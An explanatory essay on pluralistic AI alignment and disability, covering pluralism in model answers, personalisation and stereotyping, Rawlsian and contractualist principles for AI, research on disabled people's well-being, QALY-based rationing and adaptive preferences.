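*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic. To compare them, suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis, who can walk short distances but with pain, asks a chatbot whether she should start using a wheelchair. Some people would tell her to keep walking for as long as she can, some to use a chair only for long trips, and some to use it whenever it lets her do more.

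An "Overton pluralistic" model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The chatbot would give the woman all three answers and the reasons for each.

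A developer could find the window by surveying people, grouping similar answers and dropping those with too little support. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of those surveyed. If 60% of them favour using the chair freely, and only 4% of everyone else does, that answer has 4.6% support overall. A 5% cut-off would remove the answer most wheelchair users favour. But a window that is too wide creates false balance, making a weak answer appear as good as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. That would help the woman only if the chatbot also told her whose support it was counting.

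An earlier system produced answers that cover a range of views by having a language model draw on several others, each trained to represent a community, and summarise their responses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to cover the range by itself.

A steerable model answers from a chosen perspective, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value. If the woman asked for the view of experienced wheelchair users, it would probably recommend the chair. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as steering towards one user's values. If the woman cared more about seeing her friends than about how she reached them, a model steered towards her values might also recommend the chair, but on the basis of that preference.

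A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does. With the figures above, it would recommend free use of the chair to about one in 22 people who asked if it matched the general public, and to three in five if it matched wheelchair users. This is useful for predicting survey results, but a person who asks once gets an answer chosen at random. Sorensen and colleagues point out that such a model also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that nobody knows which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

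The range of answers is probably most useful to her at first, since she may never have heard what wheelchair users think. Steering becomes more useful once she knows what she wants from the decision. But none of the three methods avoids the problem of standing, because the developer still has to decide whom to survey, which perspectives to offer or which population to match.

### Learning each user's preferences

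In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that current training serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on all their ratings will be direct. A user who prefers caveats may also be in the minority on formality and amount of detail, in which case the model suits her badly in all three ways.

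Most people probably differ from the majority in at least one of their tastes. If 80% of people share the majority taste on each of ten unrelated matters, only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) share it on all ten. Real tastes tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be higher. A person with an unusual body or mind may differ from the majority more often, and on matters that affect her more.

Developers can personalise a model by adding a user's stated preferences and past conversations to its input. They can also train a small add-on for each user, or split the reward model into a shared part and a part for each user. Some training algorithms distinguish between groups of raters instead of individuals. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing headlines in a particular author's style. These gains are good evidence that models can learn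 a person's habits, but weaker evidence that they can learn their values.

Critics reply that hundreds of millions of people already use the existing models and seem satisfied. Gârbacea answers that these users have nothing better to compare the models with, and that overall satisfaction hides how badly the models serve some people. For example, if 95% of users rate a model 9 out of 10 and the other 5% rate it 2, the average is still 8.65.

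A more serious worry is manipulation, since a system that has learned what frightens or flatters someone can use that against them. Gârbacea replies that forcing everyone to use a system built for the majority is also a kind of manipulation, but this is unconvincing because an answer that suits someone badly does not exploit their weaknesses. Her practical safeguards are better. She would let users see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them. She also worries that a system could satisfy people's present tastes so well that they never develop new ones, so she would have it keep showing them other points of view.

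### Where personalisation stops working

Gârbacea says that personalisation helps users with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This is true only when one user's answers do not affect other people. Suppose an AI system controls a pedestrian crossing. Most people cross in 10 seconds, but 5% use walking frames and need 20. If the system allowed everyone the average time, 10.5 seconds, a man with a walking frame would be about halfway across when the traffic started. The city could give him a card that requests extra time, which would keep the crossing time short for everyone else. But drivers would still have to wait while he crosses, and the city must decide how long a wait is acceptable.

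Personalisation can also go wrong when a user mentions a group he belongs to. If the system has little other information about him, it may rely on that label, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can stereotype the people they describe. For example, if a man mentions that he is deaf when he asks for holiday ideas, the system might leave out every music festival, even though he loves feeling the bass through the floor. He would have received better suggestions if he had not mentioned his deafness. Researchers have begun to test for this by comparing the advice chatbots give to users who do and do not say they are autistic.

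Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need to consider attributes in combination, such as what young deaf people who like dancing want. But each added attribute leaves fewer people to learn from. If four unrelated attributes each fit one person in twenty, only about six people in a million have all four. It would be simpler to ask someone directly whether they like festivals. Withholding personal details doesn't fully protect people from stereotyping either, since Gârbacea notes that systems can infer sensitive facts, including health conditions, from apparently harmless preferences.

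Gârbacea would let tone, format and level of detail vary freely between users, but would keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection for third parties the same for everyone. The woman with multiple sclerosis can ask for blunt answers, for instance, but no user profile should lead a chatbot to tell her that a useless supplement will cure her.

Gârbacea puts sensitive topics and "vulnerable populations" between these categories, and allows personalisation for them only with safeguards. A company that classed all disabled users as vulnerable might soften the news about how the disease progresses, even after the woman had asked to hear it plainly. Gârbacea's rule that users can contest what the system does would help her, but someone still has to set the limits. Gârbacea would set them through open deliberation, much as legal systems make rules for people with different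 values. Personalisation therefore depends on some shared principles.

### Principles for people who disagree

Gabriel thinks designers should look for a fair way to choose principles for AI systems, rather than look for the true moral theory and build it in. Every leading theory, at least in Western philosophy, either has implausible implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory could not persuade everyone else of it because, as the political philosopher John Rawls argued, reasonable people reach different conclusions about value. Building the theory into a powerful technology would then mean imposing it on people who don't accept it. Gabriel's approach starts from the idea that people are free and equal. That is a moral assumption too, but people with very different views of the good life can share it.

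People may support the same principle for different reasons, which Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". One person supports human rights because she thinks life is sacred, another because he thinks they promote welfare. Gabriel considers human rights a promising basis for aligning AI, but sees a trade-off. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to goods such as health care and education give more guidance but have less support. Disabled people often need the second kind, because a right not to be attacked, for example, doesn't require architects to provide an alternative to stairs.

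People can also agree on a principle without agreeing on what it means. Gabriel describes a review of 84 AI ethics documents by Jobin and colleagues. The documents converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented among the documents.

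LaCroix argues that values shared by everyone would have to be too abstract to guide a system. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each of a thousand people independently had a 99% chance of accepting a specific rule, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about one in 23,000. People can make unanimity easier by talking to each other or by choosing a vaguer rule.

Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. He expects they would want AI systems to be safe and open to human control, and might give priority to the worst-off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants, that tested a version of this. Participants who did not know their position were more likely than those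 who did to choose principles that favour the worst-off, and to endorse them on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk.

People reasoning behind the veil can still disagree about how much a rare bad outcome should count. Harsanyi used a similar device to defend adding up utilities, reasoning that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should choose the highest average. Suppose one policy gives 99 people a well-being of 10 and one person a well-being of 2, while another gives all hundred people 9. The averages are 9.92 and 9, so Harsanyi would choose the first policy. Rawls would choose the second, because its worst-off person does much better. For someone with a rare disability, the choice between these two rules may matter more than whether the veil is used at all.

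In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling would align AI systems with principles that come out of a fair process. They object to two common alignment targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because both give a system too little guidance on what to do when several parties are involved, and too little weight to the need to justify its behaviour to the people it affects.

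An AI system might schedule home care for a disabled man who wants to go to bed at midnight, while his care worker wants to finish at ten. She would have to work late every night if the system followed only his intentions, but following only hers would deny him an adult's control over his bedtime. Instructing the system to be helpful doesn't settle whom it should help. Both have a claim, so the system needs a principle for weighing them, such as one late shift a week at higher pay. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise looks for principles that determine how far each party's claims should extend, and proposes choosing them through fair social deliberation.

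Deliberation may never produce agreement on controversial questions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests relying less on public involvement in training and more on holding AI systems accountable to the people they affect. People often accept decisions by unelected officials who answer indirectly to voters and give reasons that others can challenge. Under this model, a care worker need not have helped write the scheduling rule that kept her late, but she must be able to find out why it did so and appeal against it.

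### Norms for each role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow the norms of its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. Different kinds of system would therefore follow different principles. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to an ideal of good assistance.

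Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that training already works partly in this way, whatever its developers call it. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they personally want it. Their ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, and some raters know more about that standard than others. They suggest that developers could choose the raters whom a harm affects most directly, or even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. If only one of twenty raters uses a wheelchair, and she alone finds a joke about wheelchair users degrading, developers could let her judgement decide.

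On their account, a good assistant is open about being unsure what a person wants. It accepts that some options are too different to rank, and helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It allows her values to change without manipulating them, and it won't harm other people for her sake. It might ask the woman with multiple sclerosis what she has stopped doing because of the pain, and help her borrow a wheelchair for a week. It would not give her a survey of opinion or a guess based on her profile.

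But ideas about roles can also come from typical people. Many would say that a good care assistant encourages independence. A man who takes forty minutes to dress himself may prefer help so he can get to work on time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that people like him should help negotiate the norm, so their proposal depends on his taking part.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that when people cannot agree, we use norms those people would hypothetically agree to. They would let people run separate systems that hardly affect anyone else, and hope for at least minimal safety standards for systems that do affect others. Their practical reason is that self-interested parties can each gain from an agreement. Their moral reason is that a system's standards should be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone with nothing to offer in a negotiation can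 rely only on the moral reason.

### The people Rawls set aside

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013), many philosophers see disability as a serious challenge to theories of justice based on hypothetical agreement, mutual advantage or reciprocity. Rawls's theory is the main example. He described society as a system of cooperation for mutual advantage, and assumed that everyone's needs and abilities fall within a "normal range", so that all can contribute over a full life. People behind his veil of ignorance do not know their class or religion, but they do know that they are within this range. Rawls wanted to settle the basic principles first and deal with serious disability later, and he did not say that people outside the range have no claims.

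Leaving disability until later affects Rawls's principles themselves. He identified the worst-off mainly by goods such as income and wealth. Suppose a wheelchair user earns £30,000 and spends £10,000 on equipment and adapted transport, while her neighbour earns £28,000 and has no such costs. She is better off by income, but has £8,000 less to live on. Amartya Sen made this kind of objection, arguing that people with different bodies need different amounts of resources to do the same things.

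Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that Rawls conflates the question of who chooses the principles of justice with the question of whom they are for. A man who has never used language cannot sit on a panel that writes rules for AI systems, but the rules can still be for him. Nussbaum would begin with every person's entitlement to a decent minimum of goods such as health, play and relationships with others. People have these entitlements because of their dignity, not in return for what they contribute.

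Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, criticises theories of justice that start from independent adults. In *Love's Labor* (1999) she points out that everyone begins life dependent on others and many end it that way. Their carers cannot bargain as free and equal parties either, because they must put someone else's needs first. Kittay would therefore count care, and support for those who give it, among the things a just society must provide. An AI system that balanced only a disabled man's wishes against his insurer's budget would leave out the sister who gets up at night to care for him. The encyclopedia entry's 2026 revision similarly says that the problems disability raises for justice are rarely unique to disability.

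Some defenders of Rawls respond by extending the veil of ignorance to cover severe disability. If the parties do not know whether they have such a disability, or if each acts as a trustee for someone who may have one, they have reason to reject principles that neglect severely disabled people. But if the worst-off always come first, a society might spend almost everything on people whom the extra money barely helps. The trustees could instead choose a guaranteed minimum, which would be close to Nussbaum's position. They would also need to know what is good for people who cannot tell them.

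T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism does not rest on mutual advantage. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject because they want to be able to justify themselves to others, so it does not matter whether the others have anything to offer in return. He also allows a trustee to object on behalf of someone who cannot.

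Critics of Nussbaum add that she too relies on an overlapping consensus to justify her list, and that people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot take part in either a consensus or a contract. Every method of choosing principles by discussion seems to exclude them. The objection from disability is therefore strongest against bargains for mutual gain, and much weaker against agreements that must be justifiable to everyone they affect. If companies, governments and paying customers bargained over the norms for care robots, they might settle on a robot that keeps residents quiet. A trustee for a resident who cannot speak could reasonably reject that norm, because the robot could satisfy it by sedating him.

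## Who is right about life with a disability

A trustee who speaks for a disabled person and an AI system that weighs her interests against other people's both need to know how well her life is going. They could ask disabled people or the general public, and the answers would differ. Researchers have tried for nearly fifty years to find out how large the difference is and who is closer to the truth.

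### The disability paradox

Many people with serious, lasting disabilities say they have a good life, although most outsiders would not expect it. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people to find out why. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent. Both satisfied and dissatisfied people explained their answers by whether they had found a balance between body, mind and spirit, and by how they got on with the people around them.

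That figure refutes the view that a serious disability rules out a good life. It can't show that disabled people are as satisfied as everyone else, because the interviews included only disabled people, and nearly half of them did not give a good rating.

Many people hold the stronger belief that those who become paralysed are as happy as before within a couple of years, usually citing a 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims by Philip Brickman and colleagues. Hiller (2023) points out in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* that the study did not find this. Its 29 participants with spinal cord injuries rated their happiness about a year after the accident at 2.96 out of 5, and their happiness before it at 4.41. Brickman's team was surprised that the later rating was still above the scale's midpoint of 2.5. The size of the fall is uncertain, because people rated their earlier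 happiness from memory, and an accident may make the past look better than it was.

The stronger belief also appears in philosophy. Barnes, who defends the view that disability is a mere difference, quotes two legal scholars who wrote that "a massive body of research" shows little or no permanent loss of enjoyment. Hiller looked up the three papers they cited. Only one was a broad survey of life satisfaction, and it found that disabled people were more than four times as likely as others to be dissatisfied. But over two-thirds of disabled people were satisfied, as were about half of those with very severe disabilities.

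### Does satisfaction recover?

Panel studies interview the same people every year, so researchers can compare what people said before and after becoming disabled without relying on their memory. Richard Lucas did this in 2007 with large German and British panels. In the German panel, people with mild disabilities became only slightly less satisfied. Those with moderate or severe disabilities became much less satisfied and had not recovered five years later. After Lucas allowed for changes in work and income, their satisfaction was still half a standard deviation below where it had started, a drop that would take someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 31st percentile.

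In 2008, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee used the same panels and found somewhat more recovery, though people with severe disabilities still had a lasting loss of satisfaction. In a follow-up by Powdthavee, people who had been seriously disabled for at least four years rated their satisfaction at an average of 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint.

Ricardo Pagán-Rodríguez reached a different conclusion using the German data. Five years after the onset of disability, men aged 21 to 58 were not significantly less satisfied than they had been three years before it. Hiller gives two reasons to doubt that this shows adaptation. About 63% of the sample counted as disabled because they had reported poor health two years running, and the study kept people in after the first year even if they were no longer disabled. Men who had recovered from a bad illness would therefore appear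 to have adapted to a disability.

Including people who recover can substantially distort an average. Suppose satisfaction falls by one point for each of 100 people when they become disabled. If 40 of them later regain both their health and their old satisfaction, the average loss shrinks to 0.6, even though none of the 60 who are still disabled have adapted. Recovery on this scale is realistic. In *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, Hashmi, Keating and colleagues (2024) found that Australians who reported one disabling condition had a 25% chance of reporting none at the next interview.

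Two recent British studies also seem to disagree, although both use data from the Understanding Society survey. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability* (Stockel, 2023) followed 9,543 people who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their life satisfaction dropped sharply and then partly recovered, and it recovered more than their ratings of their own health. *Exploring the Impact of Disability Onset on Individual and Family Wellbeing* (Poole, 2022) studied working-age people, grouped by the severity and duration of their disabilities. Long-term disabilities that were not severe had no measurable effect on life satisfaction, but severe long-term ones lowered it by 0.7 to 1.3 points on a 7-point scale, with no sign of recovery after seven years.

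Both results can be true if people with milder conditions recover and people with severe ones do not. Stockel found that the first drop and the later adaptation both varied considerably with severity. Poole found that living with a partner when the disability began roughly halved the loss.

Findings from Australian panel data are similarly mixed. Hiller describes a 2018 study by Melanie Jones and colleagues in which satisfaction fell steeply at the onset of disability and stayed down, even though people eventually became as content with their incomes as before. Hashmi and colleagues followed 3,724 disabled people from 2011 to 2021. About 33% had a high quality of life throughout, and 36.5% had a low one. Another 18.9% improved from a moderate level, and 11.6% declined.

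Those last figures come from Hashmi and colleagues, who used a score that combines answers about pain, energy, mental health and physical ability, rather than a measure of satisfaction. A woman who cannot climb stairs loses points however much she enjoys her life, so using the score partly assumes that disability makes life worse, which the disability paradox calls into question.

### How the evidence corrects both sides

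Hiller searched for every study since 2000 that compared disabled and non-disabled people's well-being in Western countries, and found ten. He added a sample of studies on 13 conditions. Every general study that compared the two groups at a single point in time found lower average well-being among disabled people. But the averages were mostly on the good side of the scale, and well-being differed greatly between conditions. People with spinal cord injuries, Parkinson's disease or rheumatoid arthritis reported a clearly lower quality of life than others. Adults with spina bifida, which is present from birth, were as satisfied as anyone else. So were adults with cerebral palsy in one study, although a meta-analysis of children and adolescents with cerebral palsy found a large gap.

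Part of the average gap comes from how society treats disabled people. Hiller cites a British study in which differences in social circumstances accounted for 73% of it. He also cites a survey of 21 European countries that found a gap in every country, but a smaller one in rich countries with generous support. Even in Finland, where disabled people did best, their emotional well-being was about half a standard deviation below average. Lack of energy explained more of the gap in that survey than work or social contacts did. Other studies point to pain and poor sleep. Hiller concludes that social barriers cause some of the loss but not all of it.

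Some social losses have no social cause, as Hiller says, so it would be a mistake to read the 73% as the share that society causes. If migraines keep a woman at home, a statistical model will attribute part of her unhappiness to isolation, though neither ramps nor better attitudes would have helped her go out. The opposite error is also possible, because a model may attribute a man's exhaustion to his impairment when it comes from spending three hours a day on buses that can barely take his wheelchair. No study has cleanly separated the effects of society from those of impairment.

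The same difficulty affects the claim that the paradox disappears once researchers consider people's circumstances. *Explaining the disability paradox* (Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2012) analysed a survey of 18,760 Swiss residents. It found that impairment was linked to how healthy people felt only through limits on what they could do and through circumstances such as social support. This fits the idea that a man with a wheelchair, a helpful wife and an accessible town can feel perfectly healthy. But the survey covered only one point in time, so it can't show what caused what. Its list of impairments also included sleeping badly and having a high body mass index, and about 70% of the population had at least one impairment on the list, so it is a weak test of what happens to people with severe disabilities.

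Hiller's evidence suggests that acquiring a disability usually makes people somewhat worse off, and would do so even if society were fairer. This counts against Barnes's view, but his evidence also counts against the view that disabled lives are mostly bad. In *How Disability Affects Well-being*, on the Blog of the APA, Hiller criticises the philosopher Peter Singer for judging disabled people's well-being without properly consulting the research. Much of Singer's discussion concerns parents choosing whether to have a disabled child, and some conditions people are born with have little or no effect on adults' satisfaction.

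Barnes examined the data herself in a later book, *Health Problems*, and told Hiller that *The Minority Body* would have been better if she had done so there too. She is less convinced than he is that the studies agree, because they define disability and well-being in many different ways.

### Why outsiders guess too low

People without disabilities expect a much larger gap between how disabled and nondisabled people rate their lives than researchers find. They may think only about what a disability takes away, or forget that people adapt. But disabled people's ratings could also be misleadingly high, because disabled people use the scale differently or because surveys miss those who are worst off.

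*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) tested several of these explanations at once. The researchers gave handheld computers to 49 kidney patients who needed a machine to clean their blood three times a week, and to 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week the computers beeped at random moments, and participants rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). If patients are miserable but hide it when they sum up their lives for a researcher, dozens of reports on particular moments should reveal it.

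The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy people's was 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.38, which meant feeling bad more often than good. The patients actually felt good more often. They did not exaggerate their mood afterwards, since they remembered the week's average as 0.70, the same as they had reported at the time. The healthy people remembered theirs as 0.60, slightly worse than it had been.

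The patients knew how their own lives felt, but they also made a mistake by overestimating how much better their mood would have been if they had never been ill. They thought it would have averaged 1.16, well above what healthy people reported.

These results support the idea that people adapt to disability, but they don't explain why outsiders fail to foresee it. In experiments published in 2005, Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson found that people predicted a better life with a disability after thinking about how their feelings about past misfortunes had faded. Reminding people of everything that would stay the same made little difference. This suggests that outsiders' predictions are too low more because they forget about adaptation than because they dwell on what would change.

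Adaptation also depends on more than time. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel into a bag outside the body. Patients with permanent colostomies adapted and those with temporary ones did not, which is probably the opposite of what outsiders would guess. The difference may arise because people who expect their old life back have less reason to adjust to a new one.

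The scale might still be the problem. A man with lung disease may call his life 75 out of 100 and mean 75 for someone with bad lungs. People do shift their standards this way. In one experiment, older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was defined as perfect health for someone their age than when it was defined as perfect health for a 20-year-old.

In *Are They Really That Happy?*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues tested whether patients rate their own illness higher only because they use bigger numbers. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down. Each group of patients ranked its own illness higher than healthy people did, but rated the other illness much as healthy people did. The three groups' average ratings across the whole list were the same. Patients who merely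 used bigger numbers would have rated everything higher and left the order unchanged.

The same survey shows how far outsiders overestimate the loss:

| Quality of life, from 0 to 100 | Lung disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| People with neither illness, rating the illness | 54.4 | 63.6 |
| Patients, rating their own lives | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| People with neither illness, rating their own lives | 82.7 | 82.7 |

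People with neither lung disease nor diabetes rated life with lung disease 28 points below their own lives, but the patients' lives were only about 10 points below. For diabetes, the figures were 19 and 4. Outsiders were right that illness makes life worse, but they overestimated how much.

Some of the error may come from the question, which described breathlessness in two lines and left out the rest of a patient's life, such as grandchildren or a garden. Even lung patients rated this description well below their own lives, and only slightly higher than other people rated it. Milder illness doesn't explain the gap, since patients who said the description matched their condition rated their own lives at 72.3.

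None of this helps with people who never answer. Only 35% of the eligible dialysis patients agreed to join the study by Riis and colleagues. Most of those who refused still filled in a short questionnaire, and their average mood was 0.74, so refusals probably did not distort that result. Other studies exclude some people from the start. For *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* (2021), Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues interviewed 28 stroke survivors about the paradox, leaving out anyone with severe language or cognitive problems. Nobody in their sample was both significantly disabled and in poor health by their own account. A study without such people can explain why some disabled people feel well, but it can't show how common that is.

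People missed by surveys would have to be numerous or very unhappy to change the overall picture. If a survey finds an average satisfaction of 7 out of 10 but misses a tenth of disabled people, whose average is 3, the true average is 6.6. But there is almost no data on some groups. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* (Graham, 2021) discusses patients who cannot move or speak and whose doctors believe they are unconscious. Brain scans show that roughly 15% of them are aware. A few have answered questions by imagining one activity for yes and another for no. One of them, a man thought to have been unaware for 12 years, reported that he was not in pain and liked watching hockey on television. His answers are weak evidence about the other patients, but there is even less evidence for the public's guess that such a life is unbearable.

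### When a health service has to choose

Health services have to decide which treatments to pay for even while researchers disagree. Many use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is a year of life multiplied by a rating of its quality. The rating is 1 for full health and 0 for a state no better than death. One way to get a rating is to ask how many years of life a person would give up to be healthy. Someone who thinks ten years with a condition are worth six in full health rates the condition at 0.6.

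Suppose the public rates a condition at 0.6 and people who have it rate it at 0.8. The choice between these ratings affects two kinds of treatment in opposite ways:

| What the treatment does | Public's rating (0.6) | Insiders' rating (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives someone ten more years with the condition | 6 QALYs | 8 QALYs |
| Cures someone who has ten years to live | 4 QALYs | 2 QALYs |

If the life-extending treatment costs £150,000, it costs £25,000 per QALY using the public's rating and £18,750 using the rating given by people with the condition. If the cure costs £60,000, it costs £15,000 per QALY using the public's rating and £30,000 using the other. A health service that pays up to £20,000 per QALY would fund only the cure if it used the public's rating, and only the life-extending treatment if it used the rating given by people with the condition. No single rating would get both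 treatments funded for disabled people who want them.

Riis and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people rated it at 0.39. Ten years on dialysis are therefore worth 5.6 QALYs by the patients' rating and 3.9 by the healthy people's. A transplant that restored full health for those ten years would add 4.4 QALYs by the first rating and 6.1 by the second.

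Not every study finds such a gap. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* mentions one meta-analysis that found no significant difference between patients' and the public's valuations, and a larger, later one that found a significant difference. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that much of the difference comes from how researchers obtain the ratings.

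Even the insiders' rating puts disabled people at a disadvantage when they compete with others for treatment. A life-saving operation that gives a non-disabled patient ten more healthy years produces 10 QALYs, while the same operation for someone with the condition produces 8. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, since a person who already has a disability is less likely to be saved because of it.

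Oregon ran into this objection when it tried to ration health care openly. In 1989 the state decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people, to more residents and pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission ranked about 700 pairs of conditions and treatments, partly using a telephone survey in which around a thousand Oregonians rated various symptoms and limitations. The plan needed federal approval, which Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused in 1992. His department argued that the survey quantified stereotypes about disability and that the plan would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the quality-of-life ratings, won approval in 1993 and began the programme the following year.

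Britain took another course. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service in England, has patients describe their own health by answering questions about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A formula then turns their answers into a rating, using the values that a sample of the general public gave to such descriptions. How much being unable to walk lowers a wheelchair user's rating therefore depends on the views of people who mostly can walk.

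Defenders of this arrangement say that the public pays for the health service and should decide what it values. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of the arguments on both sides, also reports the claim that patients overestimate their quality of life because they have adapted. But the public may not be valuing the state that patients are in. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that people who have never been anxious or depressed may find those conditions hard to imagine from a brief description. It adds that people in poor health may find full health hard to imagine, as the dialysis patients did.

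The United States has moved towards restricting QALYs. Since 2010 the Affordable Care Act has barred Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, from using them as a threshold for coverage. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a broader rule, effective that July, which barred hospitals, state programmes and other recipients of its funds from limiting anyone's care with a measure that discounts the value of extending a disabled person's life. Texas and sixteen other states sued over the rule in September 2024, mainly because of other provisions. Researchers could still calculate QALYs under the rule, which addressed the value of extending life rather than the value of a cure.

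One alternative is to count every added year as a full year, whoever lives it. This would remove the double jeopardy, since ten more years would count as 10 for everybody. Used alone, though, it would give the same score to a drug that gives people ten years in severe pain and one that gives them ten years without pain. That is a strong reason to keep some measure of quality as well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals to use the two together.

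### What would settle it

In a better study, researchers would ask a large panel of people without disabilities to predict how they would feel with various conditions, wait until some of them developed one, and then record those people's moods at random moments for several years. If they were happier than they had predicted, and at least as happy as their later summaries suggested, that would favour insiders' ratings. The dialysis study already gives those ratings some support for one condition, though it compared different people instead of following the same ones.

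Outsiders' ratings would gain support if patients who rated their lives as good overall were often in a low mood, or if patients gave their condition a higher number than outsiders did but ranked it the same against other conditions. Lacey and colleagues, and Riis and colleagues, looked for these patterns and found neither, but they studied only people with lung disease, diabetes or kidney failure. Outsiders' ratings would also gain support if most of the people whom surveys miss were miserable, but nobody has good data on them.

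People who have lived both with and without a disability can still disagree about what life with it is like. Lacey and colleagues cite a study in which former colostomy patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. Either the former patients had forgotten how well they coped, or the current ones had stopped noticing what they were missing. Mood diaries kept before and after patients had their colostomies reversed would help show which.

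Present evidence suggests that the best source depends on the question. People with a disability are the better judges of how good their lives are, which is what matters when someone decides whether those lives are worth extending. The best evidence for the value of curing or preventing a disability is how the same person's satisfaction changes when they gain or lose the condition, since people with and without it are poor at imagining each other's lives. Panel studies can measure this change for acquired disabilities, and they suggest a lasting loss of satisfaction in severe cases. They can't measure it for someone born with cerebral palsy, who has no earlier life without the condition to compare with.

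Measures of mood and satisfaction may also leave out things that people care about. Riis and colleagues note that healthy people may fear illness because of what it would do to their achievements or their sense of who they are. Someone could lose a career she loved and still feel cheerful most of the time. A health service could then have a perfect record of her moods without knowing everything it needs to about what she lost.

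## When a preference may be discounted as a product of hardship

A sceptic can accept that a disabled woman is content and still discount what she says by arguing that she has merely learned to want what she can get. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if it formed in response to having few options and, for that reason, may not show what is good for the person. A developer who applied this label to disabled people's preferences would have a reason to give them less weight than everyone else's, so it matters when the label is fair.

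### Sour grapes and small mercies

In the early 1980s, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster took the idea from one of Aesop's fables. A fox wants some grapes, finds he can't reach them, and decides they are sour. He no longer minds going without, but his contentment isn't evidence about the grapes.

Amartya Sen argued against measuring well-being by happiness or satisfied desires because deprived people come to accept little. They learn "to take pleasure in small mercies", as he put it in a phrase quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. His evidence included a survey of widows and widowers in India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) reports that 48.5% of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the widows. The widows suffered more from malnutrition and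 the illnesses it causes, so allocating medical care by self-reported health would have favoured the wrong group.

Martha Nussbaum describes similar cases from India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, and thought of the beatings as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln, accepted lower pay than the men as the way things were. These women differ from the fox, who deceives himself about the grapes. Vasanti knew that the beatings hurt. Philosophers have therefore proposed several tests for which preferences to distrust.

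### Three tests

Elster's test rules out a preference if a lack of options changed what the person wanted without her noticing. If a fox admits that he can't reach the grapes and deliberately develops a taste for lower-hanging fruit, his new preference passes. Taken literally, the test rules out too many preferences. Nussbaum points out that people give up childhood dreams of singing opera or playing basketball without ever deciding to, and are often better off for it.

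Ben Colburn's version is narrower: it covers only influences that have to stay hidden to work. Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* gives the example of a woman who gave up science because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. She thinks his opinion of women is nonsense, so once she realised what had put her off, it could no longer explain her choice. She would have to find another reason or change her mind.

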